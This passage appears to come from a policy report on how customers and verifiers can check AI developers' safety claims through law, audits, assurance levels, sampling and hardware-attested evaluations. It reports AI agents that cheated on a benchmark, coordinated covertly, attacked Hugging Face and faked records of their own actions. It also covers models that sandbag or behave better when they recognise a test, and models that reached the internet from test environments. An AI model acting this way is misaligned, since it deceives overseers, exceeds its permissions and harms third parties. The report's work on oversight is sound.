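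An older, more trivial case shows the same problem. According to Anthropic (2026), the company once finished its evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and its next policy extended the interval to six months. It disclosed the lapse and argued that rushing the tests made them worse. A regulator might well have granted the extension, but then the company that missed the deadline would not have made the decision.

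A developer can make its promises harder to rewrite. Anthropic can currently publish a new version of its policy on the day it takes effect. A promise of 90 days' notice before any weakening would give customers time to object or leave. The company could also let an outside body veto weakenings. Customers can write a dated version of the policy into their contracts, so later edits don't change what the developer owes them. California's SB 53 offers limited protection here, because a developer can amend its framework if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days.

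### Laws that still reach a false statement

Four general areas of American law apply to AI developers even when no AI statute covers a statement.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business conduct. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* defines deception as a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent to deceive. But private citizens can't sue under the FTC Act, and the agency can usually fine a company only if it has broken an earlier order or a specific rule.

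Several states are suing OpenAI under their own consumer laws. Eight states sued on 14 October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors. California sued in November, alleging that the company misled the public and knowingly developed models without necessary safeguards. Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development* reports that the California suit cites the attack on Hugging Face. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

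**Securities law.** Investors can sue a company over materially false statements that cost them money. This became more relevant to safety attestations when Anthropic went public in November 2026, since a false risk rating could affect its share price. Investors who allege fraud usually have to show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Courts tend to dismiss vague boasts like "our most aligned model". An opinion such as a "low" risk rating is misleading mainly if the company didn't believe it or left out facts that undermined it. Securities law protects investors, so a hospital that relied on the same rating would need another remedy.

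A customer can ask the developer to guarantee an attestation in their contract. If the developer agrees and the attestation proves false, the customer can sue, even if the developer believed it was true. The guarantee protects only the customer who negotiated it, and developers often disclaim guarantees or cap what they will pay.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan expects the law of civil wrongs, especially negligence, to be the main legal control on frontier developers until governments regulate them more strictly. An injured person can sue a developer that failed to take reasonable care.

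Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that voluntary safety standards already have legal force, because American courts ask what was reasonable and not merely what was common. In a 1932 case, a court found a breach of duty because a tugboat had no working radio receiver. Most tugboats didn't have one either, but a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo that a storm warning could have saved. A court could similarly ask why a developer skipped an inexpensive safety test that a recognised standard recommended.

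A claimant has to prove that the developer's carelessness caused the harm, and often can't recover purely financial losses. After a catastrophe, the damages might exceed the developer's assets.

Negligence law may also affect whether developers look for risks. Ramakrishnan warns that fear of liability can discourage them from investigating and disclosing risks, because someone suing them can use a record of a known danger as evidence. Kierans and colleagues think that thorough documentation reduces liability for responsible companies. Both can be right, because records help a developer that fixed the danger it found but hurt one that released the model anyway. A developer that expects to release its model whatever it finds therefore has a reason not to investigate.

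### The FTC investigation

The FTC's industry-wide investigation of AI companies could show how far deception law reaches. The agency opened it in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*.

On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents about safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October. Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing that day and warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models' design.

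By 4 November the agency had announced no formal action against either company and no date for the testimony, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). The investigation is not an accusation and may end without any finding. But the request for both marketing materials and safety records is promising for relying parties, because it would let investigators compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. Customers can't make that comparison themselves and may never see the documents.

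### No legal person

A company can own money, sign contracts and be sued, but some sources of models and safety claims can't, or no longer can.

Suppose several volunteers, known only by their usernames, release an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, with a note claiming that they removed its knowledge of dangerous biology. The volunteers are legal persons whom a court could hold liable, but someone would have to find them first. If the note is false, thousands of copies may be in use before anyone notices, and the group can't recall them. A relying party should not act on such an anonymous claim, though it may be worth testing. A company that hosts or deploys the model can test the claim and adopt it as its own.

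If a developer dissolves after making an attestation, American states usually let people sue it for a few years, but its shareholders may already have taken what was left of its money. Nobody remains to repair the safeguards or announce that the attestation is out of date. A buyer of the company's models could take over these duties, or the company could set money aside before it closes.

AI systems can also produce safety claims that no human has checked. About 7% of the transcripts that METR and Redwood reviewed after the Hugging Face attack contained fabricated records of agents' actions with software tools. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that future AI systems may do much of the research behind risk assessments and may be able to manipulate the evidence. If one model trained another and wrote its system card, the company that published the card would still be legally responsible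 for it, but its employees might not know whether the card was true.

Companies beyond a regulator's jurisdiction do not belong in this group, because they can still be sued. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, is an identifiable company with assets, and it is subject to Chinese courts. An American customer may have trouble enforcing a judgment in China, but a local representative, money held in the customer's country or an arbitration agreement can make enforcement easier. The EU's AI Act requires most foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU.

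### Legal duties for AI agents

Some legal scholars want the law to impose duties on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Under the "law-following AI" proposal by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues, agents would have to obey many of the laws that bind people, and developers would build them to refuse illegal instructions. Agents could have these duties without rights or full legal personhood. More radical proposals would make agents legal persons with their own property, so that victims could sue them.

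The case for placing a legal duty on an AI agent is strongest when the agent does something wrong that no human intended. Fraud normally requires that someone knew a statement was false. If an agent invents a test result and its developer publishes it in good faith, there may be no fraud, even if a customer relies on it. A duty on the agent would make the fabrication itself unlawful and give developers a clear standard to build to.

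Critics can reasonably object that a legal duty would be hard to enforce against an agent. An agent has no money unless someone gives it some, and nobody knows whether a fine would deter it. A company could give a risky job to an agent with almost no assets and let it take the blame. Courts would also have to decide which of a thousand identical copies broke the law, and whether an updated version inherits the liability. A legal duty also wouldn't prove that an agent follows the law, so somebody would still have to test that safety claim.

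In his later article on negligence, Ramakrishnan suggests applying human standards to a model's behaviour while leaving the liability with its developer. If a model behaved much like a serious human wrongdoer, courts would let people recover for economic or emotional harm as well as physical injury. If its behaviour resembled a crime or a deliberate wrong, the injured person could take the case to a jury without further proof that the developer was careless. Both changes would help victims without requiring a court to punish software. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, also wants companies to be responsible for harm done by their chatbots. He said logs showed the systems following instructions and not acting on their own.

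A simpler remedy is to have a named person and the company sign each safety attestation and be accountable for it. Since 2002, American law has similarly required the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to certify its accounts personally, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer already approve its Risk Reports, so they would be natural signatories.

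If an AI system did much of the work, the signatory should state which parts a human checked. The signatory also needs the authority to delay a release, or the company could choose a junior employee to blame. However, personal liability may lead a cautious executive to sign only statements too narrow to be useful to customers.

### A deposit that a liar would lose

A developer could also back its attestation with money. Suppose that lying about a model would gain it $10 million and that someone would detect the lie a quarter of the time. If the developer has lodged a deposit *D*, which it loses when caught, its expected profit from lying is

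$10 million − 0.25 × *D*.

This is negative only if the deposit is above $40 million. In general, the deposit must exceed the gain divided by the chance of detection.

The answer depends on the assumptions that the developer cares only about its average profit, keeps the $10 million even if caught, always loses the deposit when caught, never loses it when honest, and faces no other penalty.

| Assumption | Deposit must exceed |
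|---|---|
| As above | $40 million |
| A caught developer must also give up its gain | $30 million |
| Only 80% of detected lies lead to forfeiture | $50 million |
| An honest developer has a 5% chance of wrongly losing the deposit | $50 million |
| The chance of detection is 10% | $100 million |
| Lying gains $1 billion | $4 billion |

The required deposit is larger if honest developers can lose it by mistake, because honesty is then less rewarding. With a $50 million deposit and a 5% chance of losing it by mistake, an honest developer would lose $2.5 million on average. A precise claim reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since even the test in the rewritten Astra claim would occasionally fail a model that was as safe as promised.

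The detection figure is the least reliable, because a developer that lies will probably hide the evidence too. A large deposit therefore works much better if an investigator can inspect the records. The $40 million is based on what the developer would gain from lying, and the lie could do far more damage than that.

A third party should hold the money, such as a bank under an escrow contract that protects it from the developer's other creditors. An independent arbitrator should decide whether the developer forfeits it, because customers who stood to receive the money and auditors paid by the developer would both have a financial interest in the decision. The arbitrator could first compensate customers who had relied on the lie and give the rest to a fund for safety research. A small reward for whoever exposed the lie would improve detection, though it might also attract false claims.

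If the developer forfeits the deposit only for deliberate lies, it has little extra reason to check its own work. If it forfeits the deposit for any false statement, it will check more carefully but may also say less. Making it forfeit the deposit for lies and careless false statements seems the best compromise, although the arbitrator would have to judge how careful the developer had been.

The arrangement needs no AI law, but it needs contract law so the bank knows whose instructions to follow if the developer objects. It could work well for a foreign company willing to leave money in its customers' country. It would be much less useful for startups and volunteers, who may be honest but don't have $40 million to deposit.

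### The dispute over voluntary assurance

Depp, who writes for the Committee for Justice, an American legal advocacy group, opposes requiring developers to seek official approval before they release a model. He argues that no finite set of tests can certify a model as safe, because its risks depend on how hospitals, banks and criminals use it. Large companies can afford the paperwork more easily than startups, so approval may protect them from competition. People could also mistake a certificate for a government guarantee. The certificate might also protect the company from lawsuits. The US Supreme Court, for example, barred certain claims about the design of medical devices that the government had approved. Depp would rely on continuous testing and existing fraud, contract and negligence law.

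Voluntary commitments have had some success. Anthropic credits its 2023 policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months and helping to shape later laws. Companies have also paused work without a legal order. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to their own recent pauses in testing and releasing models.

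But they did so while calling for tighter rules. Anthropic writes in its policy that the best way to carry out its industry recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all relevant developers and judge their safety arguments. Williams and Freund reply that a company with this view should campaign harder for regulation. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits on how capable models may become until researchers understand them better. If those limits were voluntary, every company would have the same reason to abandon them that Anthropic gave for dropping its pause pledge.

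Ramakrishnan thinks lawsuits after the event are inadequate, and in some ways harmful, because liability discourages developers from investigating risks that society depends on them to discover. He wants a government body or neutral experts with the power to make sure developers investigate properly. Depp would answer that officials can require only known safety methods, while competing companies discover better ones.

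Depp's position depends on legal duties under fraud, contract and negligence law. He and Ramakrishnan disagree mainly about whether the law should step in before anyone suffers harm. Voluntary assurance may be enough for promises that are easy to keep and check, such as publishing a system card. It is much less convincing for a promise to pause, because Anthropic has explained why a company in a race may be unwilling to pause alone.

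A law could require developers to make truthful statements, keep their test records and admit an investigator, without having any official certify a model or approve its release. That would avoid Depp's objection to certificates and give plaintiffs the evidence they need for the lawsuits he prefers. It would still add paperwork, which lawmakers could limit by exempting small developers.

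## Testing the claim with access to the developer

Even if a law required developers to give a verifier access, the verifier would still have to decide what to examine. Suppose several banks hire a verifier, with OpenAI's cooperation, to check the rewritten claim that GPT-6 Astra never acted outside its written authorisation in 1,000 runs and would do so in fewer than 1% of future runs. Brundage and colleagues describe most of the steps the verifier would take, although they usually apply them to a whole company rather than a single claim.

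### One verification from start to finish

The verifier first agrees the scope with OpenAI in writing. The banks will use Astra with particular filters and tools, so the verifier should test that set-up as well as the model on its own. Before anyone knows the results, the verifier and OpenAI should also agree what the verifier may publish, because OpenAI may allow less after a bad result.

The verifier then needs access to the right version of Astra, with and without safeguards, to the original test and its logs, and to enough computing power to run everything again. Brundage and colleagues think that if OpenAI withholds something without a good reason, the verifier should count the refusal against the company. They cite financial auditing standards as a precedent.

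With access, the verifier reruns a sample of OpenAI's 1,000 runs. Astra may act differently each time, so the reruns don't have to match the originals line by line. But if Astra broke its limits in five of 100 reruns, OpenAI's claim that it never did so in 1,000 runs would be very hard to believe.

The verifier also needs new tests, because OpenAI knows its own test and may have trained Astra on similar cases, perhaps unintentionally. The verifier writes new scenarios and runs them where OpenAI can't watch, so that the company can't prepare its next model for them.

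The verifier searches the records for runs that OpenAI started but left out of the total. It also reads the release checklist, reports of earlier incidents and notes of who approved what. It then interviews staff, who may know why someone discarded a batch of runs or whether the test changed after an early failure. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to speak to people in safety, security, policy and product teams to compare the written procedure with what staff do.

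The verifier still has to show that it tested the model the banks are getting. It can send the same requests to the model it tested and the one the banks use, then compare the statistical patterns in their answers. One comparison at release isn't enough, since OpenAI could update Astra the following week.

The final report should give the scope, the methods, the conclusion and how confident the verifier is in it. It should also list what OpenAI withheld. OpenAI gets a chance to correct factual errors but not to soften the conclusion. Its board may receive a full version while the public gets one with confidential details removed.

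### Sound tests of the wrong thing

A verifier can do all this well and still mislead the banks if it chose the scope badly. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways of making an abstraction error, the mistake of judging a whole company by one part.

One possible error is portfolio blindness, which means auditing only a developer's most visible or best-behaved system. A developer may also have research models, previews for partners and special versions for large customers, and any of these could be riskier than its main product. About 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to sell, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. An audit of OpenAI's public products could have been entirely accurate and still missed that model.

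Configuration drift happens when the model stays the same but the software around it changes. After an audit, a developer might relax a filter or connect a new tool, and the audit would no longer describe the system in use.

A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still complete it as part of a longer job in which no single step looks harmful. Conversely, strong outside controls can keep a worrying model fairly safe.

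The remaining error concerns security. A company may protect its public service well but neglect its training systems, leaving the model open to theft. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier AI companies have already had research stolen.

Anthropic made a scope error in its February 2026 Risk Report by not considering risks from the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. According to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), the filters that block help with biological weapons did not work on these platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 contractors used the platforms. A setting meant only for Anthropic's employees had switched off both the filters and the logging.

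Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August report. It said it had found no clearly malicious use, but that other unknown problems now seemed more likely. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic also retroactively raised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Anyone who relied on the February report was relying on safeguards that didn't cover a large group of users.

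### Four levels of assurance

A relying party can use the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to judge how much an audit could have found. Brundage and colleagues proposed the levels in January 2026, and the dates and costs they give are rough estimates. The dates for the upper three levels depend on somebody paying for the necessary research and preparation.

| Level | Duration and cost | Access | Main methods | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 | Can auditors detect deliberate deception? |
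|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, with filters on and off; a few internal documents | Private tests for dangerous abilities; brief red-teaming; some interviews | Already possible | No |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals; samples of logs; incident records; staff in several departments | Rerunning some of the developer's tests; longer red-teaming; checking for sandbagging; matching tested and deployed models | Early to mid-2026 | Only simple forms, such as reporting only the best results |
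| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data, decisions and relevant staff | Continuous monitoring; accounting for computing power; review of major decisions as they happen | Possibly early 2027 | Most of it |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything above, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections | Several independent teams; hardware checks; rewards for whistleblowers | Possibly late 2027 | Yes, except by entirely new techniques |

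The difference between AAL-2 and AAL-3 matters most to someone who suspects the developer of lying. At AAL-2, auditors assume the samples they see are representative and the developer isn't hiding whole systems. At AAL-3, they can examine anything, and they use records of computing power to look for undisclosed training runs. They still have to trust their monitoring equipment. AAL-4 replaces most of that trust with cryptographic and hardware evidence, and Brundage and colleagues think it could eventually support agreements between rival states.

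Most existing reviews are at AAL-1, the bottom of the scale. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by its models among the first audits at this level. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of the report, a draft critique by an internal team and samples of test data.

Some later work has gone deeper, such as METR's assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. It lasted about 11 weeks and drew on internal data and staff interviews, so it resembles AAL-2 in time and access. But it answered one question about the company, whereas an AAL-2 audit would look at its practices more broadly. Nothing published so far comes close to AAL-3. Today's reviews can offer some comfort to a relying party who worries about honest mistakes, but very little to one who worries about fraud.

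Higher levels aren't always worth buying. For the small publisher that would lose $200,000, even an AAL-1 audit costs more than the loss it might prevent, though thousands of customers could share one audit.

### How many records to check

Auditors below AAL-3 depend heavily on samples. If a fraction *d* of the records is defective and the verifier picks *n* of them at random from a large collection, the chance of finding at least one defective record is

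1 − (1 − *d*)^*n*.

If 5% of records are defective, 59 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one defective record, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. The total number of records hardly matters, so 59 checks are enough for 10,000 records or 10 million.

Finding rarer problems takes far more work. The verifier would have to check 299 records if 1% were defective and 2,995 if only 0.1% were. Reviewers may also miss defects. If they notice only half of the defective records they read, they need 119 checks instead of 59.

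These figures hold only if the verifier chooses the records. A developer asked to supply 59 examples could pick clean ones and leave out the rest. The set of records the verifier chooses from must also be complete. Anthropic's faulty setting stopped the logging as well as the filters, so a verifier who drew even a million records from those logs would have found nothing wrong.

Some dangers are too rare to find by random sampling. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes how Anthropic found the four cases in which its models had reached the internet from test environments. One case from January went unnoticed until August. If each case had left a single transcript, a verifier would have needed to read over half of the 481 million at random for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Only a targeted search is practical for events this rare, and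 its designers must already know what to look for.

### What a passed test is worth

A passed test should increase confidence only if false claims would often fail it. Suppose a hospital is 80% confident that a safeguard works. A test exists that 95% of true claims and 40% of false ones would pass. After a pass, its confidence should be

(0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.40) = 0.76 / 0.84 ≈ 0.90.

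The chance that the claim is false has roughly halved, from 20% to a little under 10%. If the hospital would lose $10 million from a failure, its expected loss falls from $2 million to about $950,000. A failed test would have changed the hospital's confidence in the claim much more, reducing it to 25%.

If the developer reports selectively, so that 90% of false claims appear to pass, the same calculation gives

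0.76 / (0.76 + 0.2 × 0.90) = 0.76 / 0.94 ≈ 0.81.

The hospital has learned almost nothing, and its expected loss is still $1.9 million. The developer can cause this without falsifying any results. If a false claim has a 40% chance of passing each test and the attempts are independent, the developer has a 92% chance of at least one pass in five attempts. It can then publish the pass and leave out the failures. A complete list of attempts may therefore be more useful to the hospital than another successful test.

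Estimates of how often true and false claims pass are usually guesses, because nobody has a large collection of safety claims already known to be true or false. The hospital can still ask the verifier how often a model with a bad safeguard would have passed. If the verifier can't answer, a pass deserves little weight.

### Models that know they are being tested

A model can also make itself look safer than it is, and the developer may not know. If the model detects that it is being tested, which evaluators call evaluation awareness, it might behave more carefully than usual. It might also sandbag, meaning that it does worse than it could on a test of dangerous abilities.

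Suppose that Astra oversteps its authority in 2% of ordinary jobs but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 95% of tests. Evaluators would then see a violation in only 0.1% of runs. They would have a 37% chance of seeing none in 1,000 runs, even though the rate in ordinary jobs would be twice the 1% that OpenAI claimed. Running the test 10,000 times would give a more precise estimate of the 0.1% rate in tests but would not reveal the 2% rate in ordinary jobs.

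The Hugging Face investigation recently measured what models do when they know that a program will score them. At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and a smaller number faked some of those records. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wanted to fool the automatic scorer, not human readers. These agents were mostly trying to look more successful than they were, which is the opposite of sandbagging, but a model that can do this might also be able to fake a failure.

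Anthropic's internet incidents involved a different mistake about testing, because the company had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access when it was actually online. A model that believes it is in a test can therefore do real damage, and that belief doesn't always make it more careful.

Verifiers have some ways to check whether a model is sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not sandbagging, and also revealed many cases of cheating (METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. But those answers were also attestations, and a model's written reasoning may leave out what matters. METR expected that extending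 the method to more capable models would take considerable work.

Evidence from ordinary use is helpful because such use gives the model fewer cues that it is being tested. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but considered several supporting claims weak. METR was more confident about the low risk because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident, evidence that a customer deciding on release day would not have.

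### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Several reviews of Anthropic in 2026 show what a verifier can add even when it agrees with the developer. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic said the risk from models that automate research was very low. Its models had reached the top of most of its relevant tests, so it relied mainly on an internal survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that the survey had 16 respondents.

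In May, METR (2026) found serious problems with this evidence. The survey was small, its answer options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how badly people judge such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR wrote that on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed only because its own tests and the lack of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating an important field supported the conclusion.

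A developer could truthfully summarise that review by saying that an outside evaluator agreed with its conclusion. The sentence about external testing in the Opus 5.5 system card is no more detailed. A relying party should ask whether the evaluator also accepted the developer's argument, because an unsound argument may lead to a wrong conclusion next time.

METR's October review of the misalignment section in the August report was much more limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) used only Anthropic's internal version of the report as evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

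The 11-week assessment gave METR far more information. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A relying party who looked only at the "low" rating would have missed that possibility.

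NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that AI was much of the reason. In September, Anthropic had written in the Opus 5.5 card that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling that could be due to AI. The two statements don't quite contradict each other, because METR didn't attribute the whole increase to AI and its data ran to late October. Still, a customer who had read only the card would have gotten a much less alarming picture.

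Outsiders can't easily check METR's estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's own researchers disagreed about some of it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up.

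That is a legitimate reason to withhold technical details, though it is also convenient for a company that was about to sell shares. METR reduced the problem by reserving the right to say when Anthropic had removed something important, and by publishing a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know where they are taking METR's word. Later reviews may go further, because CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received that level of access in October.

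### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found a shared storage system where they could leave messages.

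About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Roughly 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues report that agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task but joined because they thought it would help the group.

The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, agreed on seven questions with OpenAI on 29 July. They planned to spend two days at the company, but OpenAI twice invited them back to deal with gaps in the data. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. On the last visit they received 1,196, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board.

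The verifiers tested whether this collection was complete by picking 100 messages at random and tracing each to its author. They concluded that agents in the collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Other verifiers could copy this check, which takes little effort and makes it much harder for a developer to leave out inconvenient records.

The investigators used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI and interviewed nine of its researchers. The AI agents that did most of their reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators were therefore relying partly on a model under investigation to read the evidence. They spot-checked its work but admit they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

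The faked records caused a similar difficulty. At least 96 transcripts contained them, and all of these fakes were easy to spot and appeared to be small tests. The investigators found no larger or subtler fakes, but those would have been designed to be harder to find.

According to The Decoder, METR says a thorough investigation of an AI incident would need to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour, obtain complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. At OpenAI, the investigators had interviews and nearly complete transcripts, but they could not run the main model, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers.

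The agreed scope left out much of what a customer would want to know. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned remedies would prevent another attack. OpenAI had said elsewhere that agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May. Although the investigation is good evidence of what happened over several days in July, it is weak evidence about whether OpenAI's agents are safe now.

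### Government testing by invitation

Governments have begun testing models too, but mostly when developers invite them to. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some models before release. Brundage and colleagues report that these bodies have found safety problems that developers then fixed, and that in some tests they could read a model's reasoning or internal company documents. Hersey (2025) noted in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept sharing models with these bodies although no rule required it.

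A government tester has no product to sell and may know classified details about real attackers. But it depends on the developer's goodwill, since a company that dislikes the findings can stop sending models. Brundage and colleagues also doubt that most governments can hire enough experts or move quickly enough to do most of the auditing. They would have private auditors do that work and governments set the standards and punish bad audits.

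The United States expanded voluntary testing on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government examine the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. He had cancelled the signing of an earlier version in May because he feared it would slow American companies. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. The White House described the order as a way to share "cutting-edge cyber models" and said it was not overseeing all new models.

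The director of the National Security Agency leads the process of deciding which models qualify. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, supported the voluntary approach but warned that so much discretion could let the government use reviews against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic. A company might also agree to a review mainly to stay in the government's favour, in which case the review would not be voluntary in practice.

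The Accord that six companies signed in September added no duty to submit models for government review. In November, ETV Bharat still described the administration as encouraging AI companies to police themselves. A customer therefore can't infer from a model's release that the government examined it. Even when the government has examined a model, 30 days is about the length of an AAL-1 audit, and a review of national security risks would provide little evidence about whether the model is safe for a hospital's patients.

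### What staff can reveal

Employees sometimes know about problems that no test or sample would uncover, such as a training run that the company never recorded. Brundage and colleagues include protected channels and rewards for whistleblowers among the safeguards against a developer that hides evidence.

Protection for employees who report false safety claims has a large effect on whether anyone speaks up. Suppose ten employees know that a claim is false and each decides independently whether to report it. If each has a 5% chance of reporting, the chance that at least one does is 40%. If better protection raises each person's chance to 20%, the chance of at least one report rises to 89%. Silence from staff is therefore good evidence for a safety claim only at a company where speaking up is safe. In practice, colleagues influence one another, so a frightened team may all stay silent.

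An employee who discloses a problem can be mistaken or have a grudge, so a verifier should treat the disclosure as a lead and look for records that would confirm it. A claim that someone removed 40 runs from the log on 12 August is easier to investigate than a claim that the August test was a sham, because the verifier knows which record to check. Any reward should depend on confirmation, since rewarding unconfirmed claims may encourage people to invent them.

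California's SB 53 protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the law doesn't list private verifiers among those recipients, so an engineer who answers a verifier's questions frankly may be taking a risk.

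A developer can remove much of the risk employees take in talking to a verifier by promising in a contract not to punish them for it and exempting those conversations from confidentiality agreements. The verifier should choose whom to interview, see them without managers or company lawyers present, and speak to enough people that nobody can easily identify the source of a complaint. Former employees should have the same protection, since they may know as much and have less to lose.

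## Checking technical evidence without trusting the developer

A verifier who uses interviews and samples still depends on the developer's records, and everyone else depends on the verifier. Some technical methods reduce both kinds of dependence because anyone with the right software can check the result. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) called for secure hardware and audit trails for this purpose, but accepted that some important claims can't be verified at all.

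The methods also help when both sides have secrets. OpenAI would not want to hand over Astra's weights, and a verifier with good new test scenarios would not want to show them to OpenAI, which might train on them. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that, to their knowledge, no outside evaluator has ever received unencrypted frontier weights to keep a benchmark secret.

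### One attested evaluation, step by step

Suppose OpenAI and a verifier want to prove Astra's score on a new scope test to several banks. They could use a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a processor that can sign a statement about which program it ran. Engineers also call this statement an attestation, although it concerns only software. The steps below mostly follow the design in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025).

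1. OpenAI publishes the hash of Astra's weights. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. The hash therefore commits OpenAI to one exact version of Astra without revealing the weights.
2. The verifier publishes the hash of its test and keeps the test secret.
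3. A cloud company starts a TEE. As each layer of software loads, the processor records its hash, then signs the list with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
4. OpenAI and the verifier each check this signed report before they send anything. The manufacturer's certificate shows that the chip is genuine, a random number they supplied shows that the report is new, and the hashes show which software is running.
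5. OpenAI sends the encrypted weights and the verifier sends the encrypted test. The software inside the TEE decrypts both, runs the test and calculates the score.
6. The processor signs a statement containing the model's hash, the test's hash and the score, which goes into a public log.
7. A bank, or anyone else, checks the signature and compares the hashes with the published ones.

The software hashes mean little unless people know what the software does. Trask and colleagues recommend public source code that produces exactly the same program every time someone builds it. Anyone can then repeat the build, and one honest person who gets a different hash can expose a substitution.

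The banks also need to know that they are using the version of Astra that the verifier tested. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, customers use the model in another TEE, which stops if the model's hash differs from the audited one. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the model and the model's score. If OpenAI updated Astra, the check would fail until someone tested the new version. The hash covers only the weights, so the signed statement has to list filters and tools separately.

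OpenAI could still run the test five times and publish only a passing result. Requiring every trusted execution environment to be listed in the public log before its test starts would help, because outsiders could then count the tests with no published result.

### What the first prototype cost

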